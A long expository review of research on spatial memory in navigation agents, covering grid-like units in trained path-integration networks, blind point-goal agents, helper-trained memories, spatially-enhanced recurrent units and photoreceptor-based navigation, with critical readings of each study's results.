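Arghal and colleagues chose the visible grid to keep memory and exploration out of the experiment. They had also tried hiding cells until the agent came within three cells of them. Cells stayed visible once revealed, so the models did not have to remember the layout. GPT-OSS-20B still retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The models mostly reasoned about their current position and rarely about where they had already been.

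In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do when they have to explore for themselves. Models answered questions about the layout of several rooms, either after exploring them through images or after receiving a record of an exploration. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 with the record and 46.0 when it explored for itself, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 60.5 to 57.3. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers asked models to write out their map at each step, the models sometimes placed things correctly early on and wrongly later. Simple hand-written programs covered the rooms in about nine steps. The models took at least 14, and the extra steps did not make their maps more accurate.

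## Networks trained to track their own position

The foraging agent in the open field developed a readable code for its position only when training also required it to report that position. Other researchers train networks almost solely to report their position. Some of these networks develop units that resemble position-tracking neurons in rats, and researchers have argued for years about whether the task produces the resemblance or the experimenters built it in. The same question applies to the blind agent, because Wijmans and colleagues describe its maps as emergent.

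### Path integration, place cells and grid cells

Path integration, the running total that insects keep of their own movements, can be written as

p_t = p_0 + (v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_t) × Δt

Here p_0 is the starting position, v_i is the velocity at step i, and Δt is the length of a step. An animal or network that senses only its speed and rate of turning also has to add up its turns to find the direction of each movement.

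O'Keefe and Nadel linked the cognitive map to hippocampal neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at one or a few spots. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. They come in groups called modules. All cells in a module share the same lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. The lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

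Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that such a code represents many positions with few cells and makes path integration easy. A corridor with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, would need twelve place cells, one per position. Seven grid cells would be enough, with three in a module that repeats every three positions and four in a module that repeats every four. Position 7 activates cell 1 of the small module and cell 3 of the large one, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. A step forward moves the activity in each module along by one cell, wherever the animal is, so from position 7 it activates cells 2 and 0.

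The code also gives the distance to a goal. A goal at position 10 has cells 1 and 2, which are zero and three cells further along than the cells for position 7. The goal is therefore three steps away, because three is the only distance below twelve that leaves remainders of 0 and 3 when divided by 3 and 4.

In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) designed a network by hand that tracks position and fires in grid patterns. Ten years later, other researchers reported that training could produce such patterns without hand design.

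### Grid-like units from training

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained an LSTM with 128 units on simulated rat paths in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received the rat's true starting position and heading, then only its speed and rate of turning. It had to output the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 head-direction cells, which respond to the direction the rat faces. The target for place cell i at position x was

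c_i = exp(−‖x − μ_i‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − μ_j‖² / 2σ²)

where μ_i is the cell's preferred spot and σ sets its width. This was supervised learning: at every step, the training algorithm compared the network's answer with the correct one. After 15 seconds of walking, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

The grid-like units appeared in a layer of 512 units between the LSTM and the outputs. To find them, the researchers mapped each unit's average activity across the floor and measured how well the map matched shifted copies of itself. They then rotated the resulting pattern. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so they used the score

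gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r is the correlation between the pattern and its rotated copy. A unit counted as grid-like if it beat 95% of scores from maps with their active patches shuffled. About 26 of the 512 units would pass by chance, and 129 did, or 25.2%. Over 100 retrainings with different random starts, the average was 23%.

These grid-like units developed only in networks trained with regularisation, in particular dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at each training step.

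The patterns may also be less grid-like than the count suggests. Dorrell and Whittington cite an analysis by Sorscher and colleagues suggesting that the patterns resemble grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does. In parallel work, also from 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to output plain x and y coordinates. They found grid-like and band-like units, though Dorrell and Whittington note that the grids were often square.

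### Shortcuts with a grid code

Banino and colleagues then built the network into a larger agent with a camera and trained the agent by reinforcement learning to find goals in simulated arenas and mazes. A second LSTM chose the actions. It received the current "grid code", which is the activity of the agent's counterpart to the 512-unit layer, and the grid code recorded when the agent last reached the goal.

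Banino and colleagues tested the agent in a version of Tolman's maze with five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. At first, only a corridor at one end was open. After the agent reached the goal once, the program returned it to the start and opened all five corridors, and the agent mostly chose the more direct ones. They report an average score of 124.1, compared with 60.9 for an agent that received its true position as place-cell activity and 59.7 for one with no position code. Each arrival earned 10 points, so the agent reached the goal about twelve times per episode and the other two about six times. In another maze, the agent took a shorter corridor that had been closed throughout training, while the comparison agents kept to the longer route.

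Neither shortcut requires a stored floor plan, just as the desert ants' new routes don't. An agent that knows the direction of the goal and sees an open door towards it can go through that door.

The researchers have good evidence that the agent used the goal code. When they replaced the stored goal code with the code for another spot in an open arena, the agent went straight to that spot and circled it, though the goal was not there. Silencing the most grid-like quarter of the goal code lowered the score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 for a random quarter. The grid-like units mattered more, but the difference was only two or three arrivals per episode. The agent had practised with parts of the code missing, which may have reduced the effect.

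It is less clear whether the agent needed a grid-like code. The place-cell agent did worse than the grid-cell agent even with perfect position information, so the form of the code evidently matters. But Banino and colleagues do not report an agent that received plain coordinates, which also make it easy to compute the direction and distance to a goal.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) challenged the claim that learning path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in the same kind of arena, varying the type of network, the training algorithm and the form of the target. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had a unit that scored above the threshold.

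The form of the target made the difference. No grids appeared when the networks had to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or simple bumps of place-cell activity. This is hard to square with Cueva and Wei's result, although their networks differed in other ways. Grids appeared only when a ring of inhibition surrounded each bump, as in

target(d) = α_E exp(−d² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d² / 2σ_I²)

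where d is the distance from the cell's preferred spot and the inhibitory bump, with width σ_I, is the wider of the two. Even then the settings had to be just right. In a sweep of 1,086 runs over settings where theory predicted grids, one run matched the scores of the best-tuned target. Two others with identical settings and different random starts did not.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the width of the target bumps set the spacing of the grid. Almost every network with grids had a single module, whereas a rat has several. They concluded that researchers who had never heard of grid cells would be very unlikely to discover them this way. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, maintained that grids almost never appear unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration.

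The main defence is a theory of when grids should appear. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that hexagonal grids follow from path integration when units cannot have negative activity. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves. Subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one cancels the longest waves and leaves a peak at one wavelength, so a network with limited capacity does best to represent that wavelength. Two such waves at right angles make a square grid, and three at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal one. Preventing negative activity favours the hexagonal grid. The paper also reports that trained networks fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models.

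The theory partly supports the critics because it explains why the training target matters so much. The two sides have since exchanged several more rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own model of grid cells, don't think the need for fine-tuning rules out the networks as models of the brain, because the brain could have the right settings. They are more troubled by the ring of inhibition around each simulated place field, since a plain bump fits real place cells better.

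They also show that path integration aligns the lattices. Without it, the special targets produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which experimenters don't see in animals. Other constraints can replace the special target, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves later obtained several modules by adding training terms that shape the code directly. These results suggest that path integration helps to organise a grid but rarely produces one by itself.

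Dorrell and Whittington describe trained networks that could still track position without their grid cells, because units with band-shaped patterns added up the movements. In the best-supported account of the brain, by contrast, grid cells are essential to this calculation.

A model from December 2025 provides further evidence that accuracy and grids can come apart. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, trained five variants of a path-integration network on place-cell targets. Some used spiking units, which send all-or-nothing pulses, and two additions to these were learnable firing thresholds and a graded signal. The errors below follow from the percentage differences they report:

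| Variant | Error relative to plain spiking | Spatial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spiking | 1.00 | No clear grid |
| Spiking, learnable thresholds | 0.51 | Clear grid |
| Spiking, graded signal | 0.46 | No clear grid |
| Continuous activity | 0.40 | Square |
| Spiking, both additions | 0.32 | Clear grid |

The most accurate variant had a clear grid, but the other variant with one was less accurate than two without.

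Yu and colleagues mainly asked whether path integration helps a network learn a map from images. They trained a network to predict its next view while keeping its internal state consistent with the path-integration network. In three simulated environments, this reduced the error in decoded position by 5% to 16%. Self-motion can therefore help organise a spatial code learned from vision, although the designers supplied the consistency constraint.

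### What "emergent" can mean

DeepMind (2018), the company behind Banino's network, wrote that grid units "spontaneously emerged" in it. That is true in the sense that nobody included a lattice in the training target. But readers may take "emergent" to mean that the task itself produces the result under most reasonable design choices, which is a much stronger claim. It helps to list what the experimenters supplied in each case:

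| | Banino's position-tracking network | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Correct place-cell and head-direction activity at every step | Reward for progress along the true walking route and for a correct stop |
| Position information | True starting position and heading, then speed and turning | Exact position and heading at every step |
| Surroundings | One open arena | 483 buildings, with new coordinates each episode |
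| Addition that training needed | Dropout, for grid-like units | Near-goal signal, for reliable stopping |
| What appeared without a target | Grid-like units | Readable collisions, past positions and partial floor plans |

The blind agent is the better example of spatial memory learned from reward, because no part of its training required it to describe space. But its sensor supplies the position code, so training did not produce it. Training added the ability to retain old readings and combine them with evidence of obstacles.

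Banino's 100 retrainings show that the result holds across different random starts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether it also holds when the design changes. For the blind agent, Wijmans and colleagues averaged their main results over several training runs of one design. Nobody has yet varied the agent's network type, memory size and reward to see how often a readable map appears. Training 11,000 versions would be infeasible at 2 billion steps each, but even a dozen would be informative. The mixed result for the sighted agent and the conjecture that easier solutions prevent maps give reason to expect that some of these choices matter.

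### Place-like units from reward

The visually guided agent with a chain-like memory, from October 2025, is a closer comparison because it learned from reward and had no position target. Its place-like units appeared with sparse input, whereas the units of an LSTM agent with rich input responded over scattered areas. This looks like evidence that sparse input produces stronger place-like units, but the two agents differed in both input and memory. Lin and colleagues tested the success of all four combinations:

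| Memory | Success with sparse input | Success with rich input |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of units | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The comparison of place-like responses covered only the chain with sparse input and the LSTM with rich input. Without the other two combinations, we can't tell whether the input or the memory made the difference. The agent with weaker place-like units succeeded more often, so an agent can navigate well without strong place-like units.

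Lin and colleagues showed that their agent used its spatial units. When they scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units in a later layer that were most informative about location, success fell by only 4.9%, but the average route grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Scrambling the connections of the 32 least informative units did no harm. However, the maze was the same in every episode, so the network's weights could hold a code specific to that maze, which would not help an agent in an unfamiliar building.

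### Would a blind agent have grid cells?

Nobody seems to have looked for grid-like units in a blind point-goal agent. Wijmans and colleagues report no such search, and none of the models that Dorrell and Whittington discuss is such an agent. The ordinary blind agent is an unpromising candidate because its sensor does the path integration. The second agent, which walked with its sensor readings set to zero, is a better candidate because it had to track its own movements.

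Researchers could map each unit's activity by position relative to the start and compute each map's gridness score, using an untrained network as a control. They would have to move the agent along paths that cover the open floor evenly, because an agent that keeps to the walls leaves the middle of the map blank.

Finding grid-like units would not prove that the agent has a map, because *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. The agent could also track its position accurately without such units, as most of Schaeffer's networks did. If the agent did have them, silencing them while it walked without its sensor would show whether it used them to track its position.

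## Training a memory to be useful for navigation

Nobody designed the blind agent's memory to hold a layout. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that designers could encourage such a memory through a network's architecture or training, and that agents might then navigate better. One later method does this by changing the training, and another by changing the recurrent memory's update rule.

### Blind helpers

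Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with a Mole*, turned the memory transplant into a training signal. In the original transplant, the second agent's results had no effect on the first agent. Here, the mistakes of blind helper agents change the network that produced the memory. One training step works like this:

1. A sighted main agent walks through a simulated building, while a network f updates its recurrent memory at each step.
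2. At intervals, the program hands the current memory to a batch of helpers. They have no camera, and each has a different goal nearby.
3. The helpers choose actions using the memory and their goals. The training data contain the correct action for each step, and the error is the usual one for imitation learning, summed over all helpers and steps: error = −Σ log(probability the helper gave to the correct action).
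4. The training algorithm traces this error back through the helpers to the memory they received, and then through the updates that produced it. It adjusts the weights of f as well as those of the helpers.

Suppose the main agent sees a table and then turns away. A helper whose goal is behind the table walks into the table when it should have turned left. The memory is the helper's only source of information about the table, so correcting the helper's action trains f to store the table when the main agent sees it.

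Training a sighted agent by imitation does less to develop its memory. The agent can learn to avoid tables by reacting to whatever is in view, which requires no memory, and Bono and colleagues expect training to favour this easier solution. The helpers can't use it because they are blind. Using blind helpers therefore removes the kind of easy solution that Wijmans and colleagues think prevents maps from emerging, while letting the main agent keep its camera.

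After 50 million steps, the researchers discarded the helpers and reset the part of the main agent that chooses actions. They then trained the agent on point-goal navigation by reinforcement learning for another 50 million steps.

### Helpers or a map?

A more obvious way to train a spatial memory is to make the network draw a map from it. Bono and colleagues avoided this because a map contains many details that are irrelevant to navigation, and learning them could make it harder to move the network from simulation to a real robot.

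The decoded maps are 95 by 95 cells. A network that wrongly closes a doorway four cells wide gets only four of the 9,025 cells wrong but may cut off half the building. Drawing a sofa slightly too large may make 20 cells wrong without affecting any route. A loss that counts wrong cells penalises the sofa mistake more heavily, whereas a helper's error depends on whether a mistake leads to a wrong action.

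The researchers compared the methods in clean simulation and in simulation with noisy images and movements. All of these agents had the same second phase of training:

| First phase of training | Short trips? | Clean: success / SPL | Noisy: success / SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | No | 89.6% / 71.7 | 74.6% / 55.8 |
| Imitation | No | 92.0% / 79.6 | 76.0% / 61.7 |
| Imitation and map reconstruction | No | 94.9% / 80.4 | 76.7% / 61.2 |
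| Imitation | Yes | 94.2% / 80.1 | 89.6% / 74.0 |
| Imitation and helpers, memory as an input at each step | Yes | 92.8% / 77.4 | 90.9% / 73.3 |
| Imitation and helpers, memory copied into the helper | Yes | 95.5% / 80.3 | 80.7% / 62.5 |

The paper's main comparison lists the helper method at 95.5% success in clean simulation and 90.9% with noise, but each figure comes from a different version of the method, shown in the last rows. Neither version clearly beats imitation that includes short trips, because each has a slightly higher success rate than imitation in one condition and a lower one in the other.

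Most of the resistance to noise seems to come from the short trips, since adding them to plain imitation raised success with noise from 76.0% to 89.6%. The agent trained to reconstruct maps wasn't trained on short trips, and with noise it did about as well as plain imitation alone. Its low score is therefore weak evidence against reconstruction, and a fair comparison would include the same short trips in its training.

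The helpers train the memory efficiently. When the memory learned only from the helpers' errors, the agent later succeeded in 92.9% of clean episodes and 86.8% of noisy ones. The first phase of training used 2.5 million images, compared with 50 million for plain imitation.

The helper-trained agent also did best on a real robot. Bono and colleagues ran four systems on a LoCoBot in a large office with thick carpets and an uneven floor. Each system attempted 11 episodes, with shortest paths averaging 8.9 metres. The helper-trained agent succeeded in 9, imitation with short trips in 8, reinforcement learning in 5, and a conventional system that built a map and planned on it in 4. Bono and colleagues call the differences significant, but the helper method beat imitation by only one episode. They did not test the reconstruction agent on the robot.

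### Better maps with worse navigation

Bono and colleagues also decoded maps from four agents' memories. In clean simulation, the agents with the most accurate maps were the least successful navigators:

| Agent | IoU of decoded map | Test points reached on decoded map | Success rate in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 31.0% | 37.9% | 89.6% |
| Imitation, memory erased after each short trip | 25.5% | 45.2% | 90.3% |
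| Imitation and helpers | 19.8% | 66.5% | 92.8% or 95.5% |
| Imitation, memory kept after each short trip | 11.9% | 13.2% | 94.2% |

To measure whether the maps were useful, the researchers picked points that the agent could reach in the real building and planned routes to them on the decoded map. They scored each successful route by

min(ℓ/ℓ*, ℓ*/ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the shortest route on the decoded map and ℓ* the length on the true map. If a gap in a decoded wall shortens a 10-metre route to 5 metres, the score is 0.5. Ordinary SPL would give it full marks.

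The helper-trained agent did best on this test, which Bono and colleagues take as tentative support for their method, though they call the study speculative. However, maps with too few walls can score well on the test. If success only requires a route on the decoded map, a map with no walls would succeed for every point and lose marks only for making routes too short.

The last agent in the table had the worst map on both measures but reached 94.2% of its goals. The agents walked different paths, so their decoders had different places to draw, and four agents are too few to establish a trend. Still, these results don't support the idea that a more accurate map leads to better navigation.

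### Remembering where a landmark is

In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) argue that the update rule itself is a problem, because LSTM and GRU networks remember sequences well but are poor at combining observations made from different positions.

They tested this without any navigation. In the example they plot, a simulated robot makes 15 observations along a path. At each step, the network receives a landmark's coordinates relative to the robot, a label of 0 or 1, and the robot's latest movement. At the end, the network must recall every label and give every landmark's position relative to the robot's final position. The movements in training are random, with shifts of up to 2 metres along each axis and turns of any size.

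The standard networks recalled the labels perfectly but got the landmarks' positions wrong, especially those of the earliest landmarks. S4 and Mamba, two newer designs known for long memories, did even worse on positions.

This is hard for the networks because a turn changes the coordinates of everything the robot has seen. If a landmark is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, and the robot turns left by an angle θ, the new coordinates are

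x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = y cos θ − x sin θ

A landmark 3 metres ahead ends up 3 metres to the right after a 90-degree left turn, and 3 metres to the left after a right turn. The network therefore has to multiply the remembered 3 by −1 or +1, depending on the turn.

An LSTM calculates new content for its memory from a sum:

g_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the current input, h_(t−1) is the previous output, and the other letters are learned weights. The LSTM's gates do multiply, but only by factors between 0 and 1, so they cannot reverse a sign. It can approximate the required products with many units, but this is harder to learn. Yang and colleagues added a factor that depends on the input:

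s_t = W_s x_t + b_s

g_t = tanh(s_t ⊙ (W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors number by number. Since s_t can be negative or larger than 1, a turn can now directly rescale or reverse what comes from memory. Yang and colleagues call the result a spatially-enhanced recurrent unit, or SRU. It placed landmarks accurately whether the robot had seen them early or late.

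The labels are a rather weak control, however, because a label is a single bit and a position is three precise numbers. A network that stored numbers too coarsely would pass the label test and fail the position test even if it handled turns correctly. Asking the network for each landmark's original coordinates would show how much of the error comes from poor storage.

### Stairs, mazes and training

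Yang and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning to cross simulated terrain with a forward-facing depth camera. Their final unit also had a refined gate that can hold on to old values for longer. They tested the best network of each type over 4,800 episodes in new environments:

| Terrain | LSTM success | Final SRU success |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 81.0% |
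| Stairs | 33.1% | 82.8% |
| Pits | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Overall | 63.5% | 78.9% |

About four-fifths of the overall gain comes from the stairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to stairs hiding parts of the surroundings, which makes memory more important. But the LSTM agent may have failed to learn how to use stairs. A rival agent with an explicit map had trouble learning to climb them unless it received more frequent rewards. In mazes, where remembering the layout should matter most, the gain was only 5.7 points.

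The new unit also needed mutual learning, in which two networks train side by side and the training algorithm penalises differences between their choices. The figures above come from this method. Without it, the LSTM scored 61.8% and the SRU 65.7%, a gap of only about 4 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that ordinary training settles on easier solutions before a spatial memory can form. Consistent with this, the SRU learned positions more slowly than labels in the landmark test.

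How the agents compressed the camera images also mattered. They used attention layers to pick out the relevant parts of each image. Without these layers, an SRU agent scored only 50.5%, less than the LSTM agent that had them.

The researchers tested both agents on a real robot, a Unitree B2W with wheels on its legs, in an office where they had blocked several passages. The SRU agent explored two dead ends and then found its way to the goal, while the LSTM agent kept going back and forth between dead ends. The paper describes only one such comparison. In a forest, the SRU robot reached goals more than 70 metres away, although training goals were at most 30 metres away. A laser-based system tracked the robot's position, so the agent's memory did not have to.

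### How an LSTM could still yield a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues could decode a floor plan from a blind agent's LSTM, which seems odd if LSTMs are bad at spatial memory. Yang and colleagues reply that this result involved only binary contact sensing and did not extend to vision. The blind agent has no contact sensor, but Yang and colleagues are right that its task is easier for an LSTM.

The main reason is that the blind agent's sensor reports positions relative to the start, so a doorway at (3, 2) stays at (3, 2) wherever the agent goes. The network can store that position once without updating it. In the landmark test, every movement changes the coordinates of every landmark seen so far. The blind agent also has no views to align, because it discovers obstacles only where it is standing, and the sensor gives it that position.

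The landmark test also requires more precision, because it measures errors in exact positions. An LSTM could fail it even if a floor plan as rough as the blind agent's could be decoded from its memory.

A sighted agent with a position-and-heading sensor is an intermediate case. Suppose it is at (x, y) with heading θ and sees a wall at distance d and angle φ from straight ahead. In fixed coordinates, the wall is at

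(x + d cos(θ + φ), y + d sin(θ + φ))

This again requires multiplying what the agent sees by numbers that depend on its heading, but only once, when it stores the wall. The depth-camera agent's floor plans may have been hard to decode because sighted agents don't need a map, but difficulty with this step could be another reason. Researchers could test this by converting the depth readings to fixed coordinates before they reach the LSTM. If floor plans then became easy to decode, the conversion was probably the problem.

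But fixed coordinates may not be enough for a network to learn a layout. In the maze experiments by Magnus and colleagues, every network received an estimate of its position and heading in the maze's own coordinates, but only the grid memory learned the layout. The SRU and LSTM may have failed because their training sequences were short. Training both on sequences as long as the blind agent's would be a fairer test.

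Other designers have made alignment part of the memory or the training task. The model in *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) shifts its memory to match the agent's known movements, so the network does not have to learn to do this. *Kinaema* describes a recurrent model that receives a photograph of a place and predicts where that place is relative to the agent's current position, which requires relating old views to new ones.

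### Does a better map improve navigation?

Neither Bono and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues show that a more map-like memory causes better navigation. The helpers made the memory more useful for planning routes by one measure, but agents whose memory did badly on that measure could get similar navigation scores. The SRU stored landmarks better and navigated better, but the landmark and navigation results come from separately trained networks. Yang and colleagues did not decode the navigating agent's memory, and they write that it is unclear what information it retains.

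In the same simulated terrain, the SRU agent succeeded in 78.3% of episodes, while the rival agent, which had an explicit map and a record of its recent path, succeeded in 60.4%. The rival agent's map covered the surroundings in all directions, while the SRU agent saw only what was in front of it. But the rival agent's path record went back only about 20 metres, and the agent got stuck in a corridor about 30 metres long. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent with a complete map would do.

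The maze experiment by Magnus and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that a better map need not improve performance. The grid memory did not clearly increase coverage, though it did spread the robot's visits more evenly. The researchers expect a spatial memory to help more in larger environments.

Researchers could test for a causal effect by training a single design with different amounts of pressure to store the layout, keeping the data and network size the same. They could then measure how well each agent remembers places outside its current view and how well it navigates buildings of different sizes.

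## How much seeing the point-goal task requires

To reach a point, an agent needs to know the locations of the goal, itself, and the obstacles. In the standard task, the agent receives the goal's exact coordinates, and the position-and-heading sensor gives the agent's own exact position. A camera can therefore only add information about obstacles.

An agent can also find obstacles by walking into them. An agent with a camera can see a wall from five metres away, while a blind agent has to walk there and bump into it. If it has time for the extra walking, the blind agent should still reach the goal, but by a longer path. This fits the results for the blind agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained in 2023, which reached about as many goals as an agent with a depth camera but had an SPL 20 points lower.

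The blind agent has some information about obstacles, because its position sensor also works as a crude sense of touch. The sensor therefore helps it with all three needs.

### Longer walks or missed goals?

If this argument is right, blindness should also lower the success rate when the agent is allowed few steps or is poorly trained. *Habitat* offers a test because in 2019 it compared blind agents with depth-camera agents after only 75 million training steps, with a limit of 500 steps per episode.

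Dividing SPL by the success rate, as before, separates the cost of longer paths from that of missed goals:

| Comparison | Success, blind / depth | SPL, blind / depth | Blind success relative to depth | Blind efficiency relative to depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Gibson | 62% / 89% | 42 / 79 | 70% | 76% |
| 2019, Matterport3D | 35% / 69% | 25 / 54 | 51% | 91% |
| 2023, Matterport3D | 95.1% / 94.0% | 62.9 / 83.0 | 101% | 75% |

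In the larger Matterport3D buildings, the 2019 blind agent lost far more of its score to missed goals than to detours. The 2023 agent lost score only to detours. Blindness therefore lengthens paths without reducing success only if the agent is well trained and has enough steps. The 91% figure probably overstates the 2019 agent's efficiency, because it covers only completed episodes, which were presumably easier ones where a blind agent is less likely to go astray.

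### Three blind agents

A third blind agent helps to explain why the first scored so low. Atanov, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras*, trained one as a baseline. All three agents faced 1,008 test episodes in the same 18 Matterport3D buildings, and these were apparently the same episodes:

| | *Habitat* (2019) | Atanov and colleagues (2024) | Wijmans and colleagues (2023) |
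|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 75 million | about 230 million | about 2 billion |
| Training buildings | 58 | 61 | 483 |
| Step limit | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Size of a turn | 10° | 30° | 10° |
| SPL | 25 | 44.5 | 62.9 |

The first two agents have nearly the same step limit and number of buildings, yet the second agent's SPL is almost 20 points higher. That difference is about half of the 38-point gap between the 2019 and 2023 agents, so something else must have lowered the 2019 agent's score.

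Training length is the obvious explanation for the blind agents' different results, but the evidence is mixed. In *Habitat*, the blind agents improved quickly and then levelled off well before 75 million steps. The researchers later extended training to 800 million steps and found that blind agents still came last, 3 points of SPL behind colour-camera agents in Matterport3D, though they didn't report the blind agent's own score. The 2019 agent also had a GRU, while the other two had LSTMs with two or three layers. Wider turns may have helped the 2024 agent as well, since it could turn around in six actions instead of eighteen and had more of its 500 steps left for walking.

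The choice of buildings probably matters too. *Habitat* found that agents trained in Gibson buildings did better than agents trained in Matterport3D, even when tested in Matterport3D. The researchers think this is because Gibson's routes are shorter, so agents early in training reach rewards by chance more often. The 2023 agent trained in 483 buildings, 411 of them from Gibson.

At its usual pace and efficiency, the 2023 agent would need roughly 220 steps for an average test route of 13.2 metres and about 500 for a 30-metre route. A limit of 500 steps would cut off the longest routes and the worst detours but not affect most episodes, so it can't by itself explain a success rate of 35%. Wijmans and colleagues do not report how many goals their agent reached within 500 steps, which would show the limit's effect directly.

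The 500-action limit was designed for efficient agents. In the Matterport3D validation episodes, a near-perfect agent needs 97 actions on average and 281 at most. The limit is about five times the average but less than twice the maximum, so a blind agent has little room for detours on the longest routes.

Kadian and colleagues set stricter limits when they ran sighted agents on a physical robot. They stopped an episode after 200 steps because their laboratory was small and longer episodes usually failed. They also stopped it after 40 collisions to protect the robot. A blind agent that follows walls by touching them could reach 40 collisions quickly. *Habitat* found that blind agents collided far more often than sighted ones, even in successful episodes. Success rate and SPL don't measure collisions, although SPL does fall if the agent travels farther because of them.

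Another blind agent from 2019 fell further behind a sighted one as routes got longer. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans and colleagues used it to test their guess that a sighted agent succeeds by exploiting regularities in floor plans, since a blind agent has little else to exploit until it bumps into things. The blind agent did well on short routes, which mostly require turning towards the goal and walking straight. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, its SPL was only 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. The team concluded that regularities partly explain the sighted agent's success on short routes, but that it relies overwhelmingly on its depth camera on long ones.

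That conclusion may hold for the sighted agent, but the 2023 results show that blind agents don't have to fail on long routes. The later blind agent reached some goals more than 25 metres away, and its average SPL was 62.9 on test routes nearly twice as long as those in Gibson.

### A few light sensors

If vision only has to reveal obstacles, quite poor vision might be enough. Atanov and colleagues tested this with simulated photoreceptors, each of which works like a camera with a single pixel. It averages all the light arriving from its field of view:

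x_c = (1/HW) × Σ I_c(i, j)

Here I_c is an ordinary image of H by W pixels in colour channel c (red, green or blue). Each sensor therefore gives the agent three numbers per step. The researchers arranged the sensors in 4-by-4 or 8-by-8 grids, with each sensor in a grid facing a slightly different direction. The smallest navigation set-up had two 4-by-4 grids, or 32 sensors, while the camera had 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384.

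With so few sensors, it matters a great deal where they are and which way they point. The researchers described each grid by its position on the robot's body, its orientation and its field of view, and trained this design together with the agent:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a design at random from a bell curve around the current best guess.
2. The agent navigates with those sensors. It also receives the design as an input, so a single network can learn to use many similar designs.
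3. The training algorithm shifts the guess towards designs that led to better navigation, and it also improves the agent.

The sensors' height and their tilt up or down mattered most. Poor placement could leave an agent performing no better than a blind one.

The agents faced two tasks in Matterport3D buildings, point-goal navigation and a search for a green sphere at an unknown place. The sphere had a radius of half a metre and floated 1.5 metres above the floor. In the search task, the agent still had its position-and-heading sensor but no goal coordinates. It had 1,500 steps and succeeded as soon as it came within 0.8 metres of the sphere's centre, without having to choose "stop".

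| Agent | Point-goal navigation, SPL | Finding the sphere, success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.445 | 11.9% |
| Colour camera, default position | 0.447 | 36.3% |
| Colour camera, optimised position | 0.518 | 40.5% |

In point-goal navigation, the agent with 32 light sensors clearly beat the blind agent. Light-sensor agents roughly matched a camera agent with the same small image network, but a camera agent with a larger one did better. On the sphere task, the researchers report that a light-sensor agent succeeded 31.4% of the time in a separate test, well above the blind agent's 11.9%.

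In the second task, the agent also has to see where the goal is. A camera in the default position raises SPL by only 0.002 in point-goal navigation, but it triples success in finding the sphere. The metrics differ, so the two gains can't be compared exactly, but the contrast is much too large to be explained by the choice of metric. The test buildings were the same in both tasks. The agents trained in only 10 buildings for the sphere task and 61 for point-goal navigation, but this was true of both blind and sighted agents.

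Atanov and colleagues also made the sphere transparent, and the light-sensor agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 13.2%. They took this as proof that the agent detects the sphere. The result also suggests that the sensors did little for exploration, although the paper describes the agent as an efficient explorer. An agent that searched the building much better than a blind one should run into an invisible sphere more often, but 13.2% is barely above the blind agent's score. The comparison is slightly unfair to the light-sensor agent because it had learned to search for a visible sphere.

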